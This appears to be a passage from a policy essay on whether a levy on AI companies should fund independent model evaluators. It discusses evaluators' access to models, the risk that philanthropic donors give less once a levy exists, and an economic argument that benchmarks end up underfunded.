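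Access is harder to secure than expertise. The FDA made opioid manufacturers pay for training but did not make prescribers take it, and fewer than a third took it. A levy could fail in a similar way if it made AI companies pay for evaluators but did not make them give those evaluators access to their models. A law could make access a condition of releasing a model, and a voluntary fund could at least publish every refusal to give access. Without either, an assigned evaluator might get worse access than one the company chose, because the company would have less reason to trust it.

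### Would donors give less?

Foundations may decide that evaluators no longer need their money once companies have to pay. Donors committed about $71 million to METR alone in six months of 2026, more than the hypothetical levy would raise from five companies in a year. If donors all stopped giving, the field could end up with less money and with companies as its main source of income.

Donors would still have good reasons to give. A pool would probably pay for standard assessments of the companies that contribute to it, and foundations could support work it doesn't cover, such as inventing new tests or investigating the pool itself. Koivula and Tlaie also point out that philanthropic money is unpredictable, so a field that relies on it entirely is already at risk.

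There is also an economic reason to expect too little funding without a levy. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models the producer of a benchmark as capturing only a fraction of its value to society. Suppose another $1 million of work on a test would bring $3 million of benefits, of which the producer would receive a fifth, or $600,000. The producer would not do the work, although society would gain a net $2 million from it. The model assumes this gap between private and social benefit and does not measure it, so it can't be used to set the size of a levy. The argument also applies to donors, since each can wait for another to pay.

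The assigning body could reduce the risk by introducing the levy gradually and tracking what evaluators receive from other sources. If donations fell by 30 cents for every dollar the levy raised, evaluators would still gain 70 cents. A fall of more than a dollar would leave them poorer and more dependent on whoever controlled the pool.
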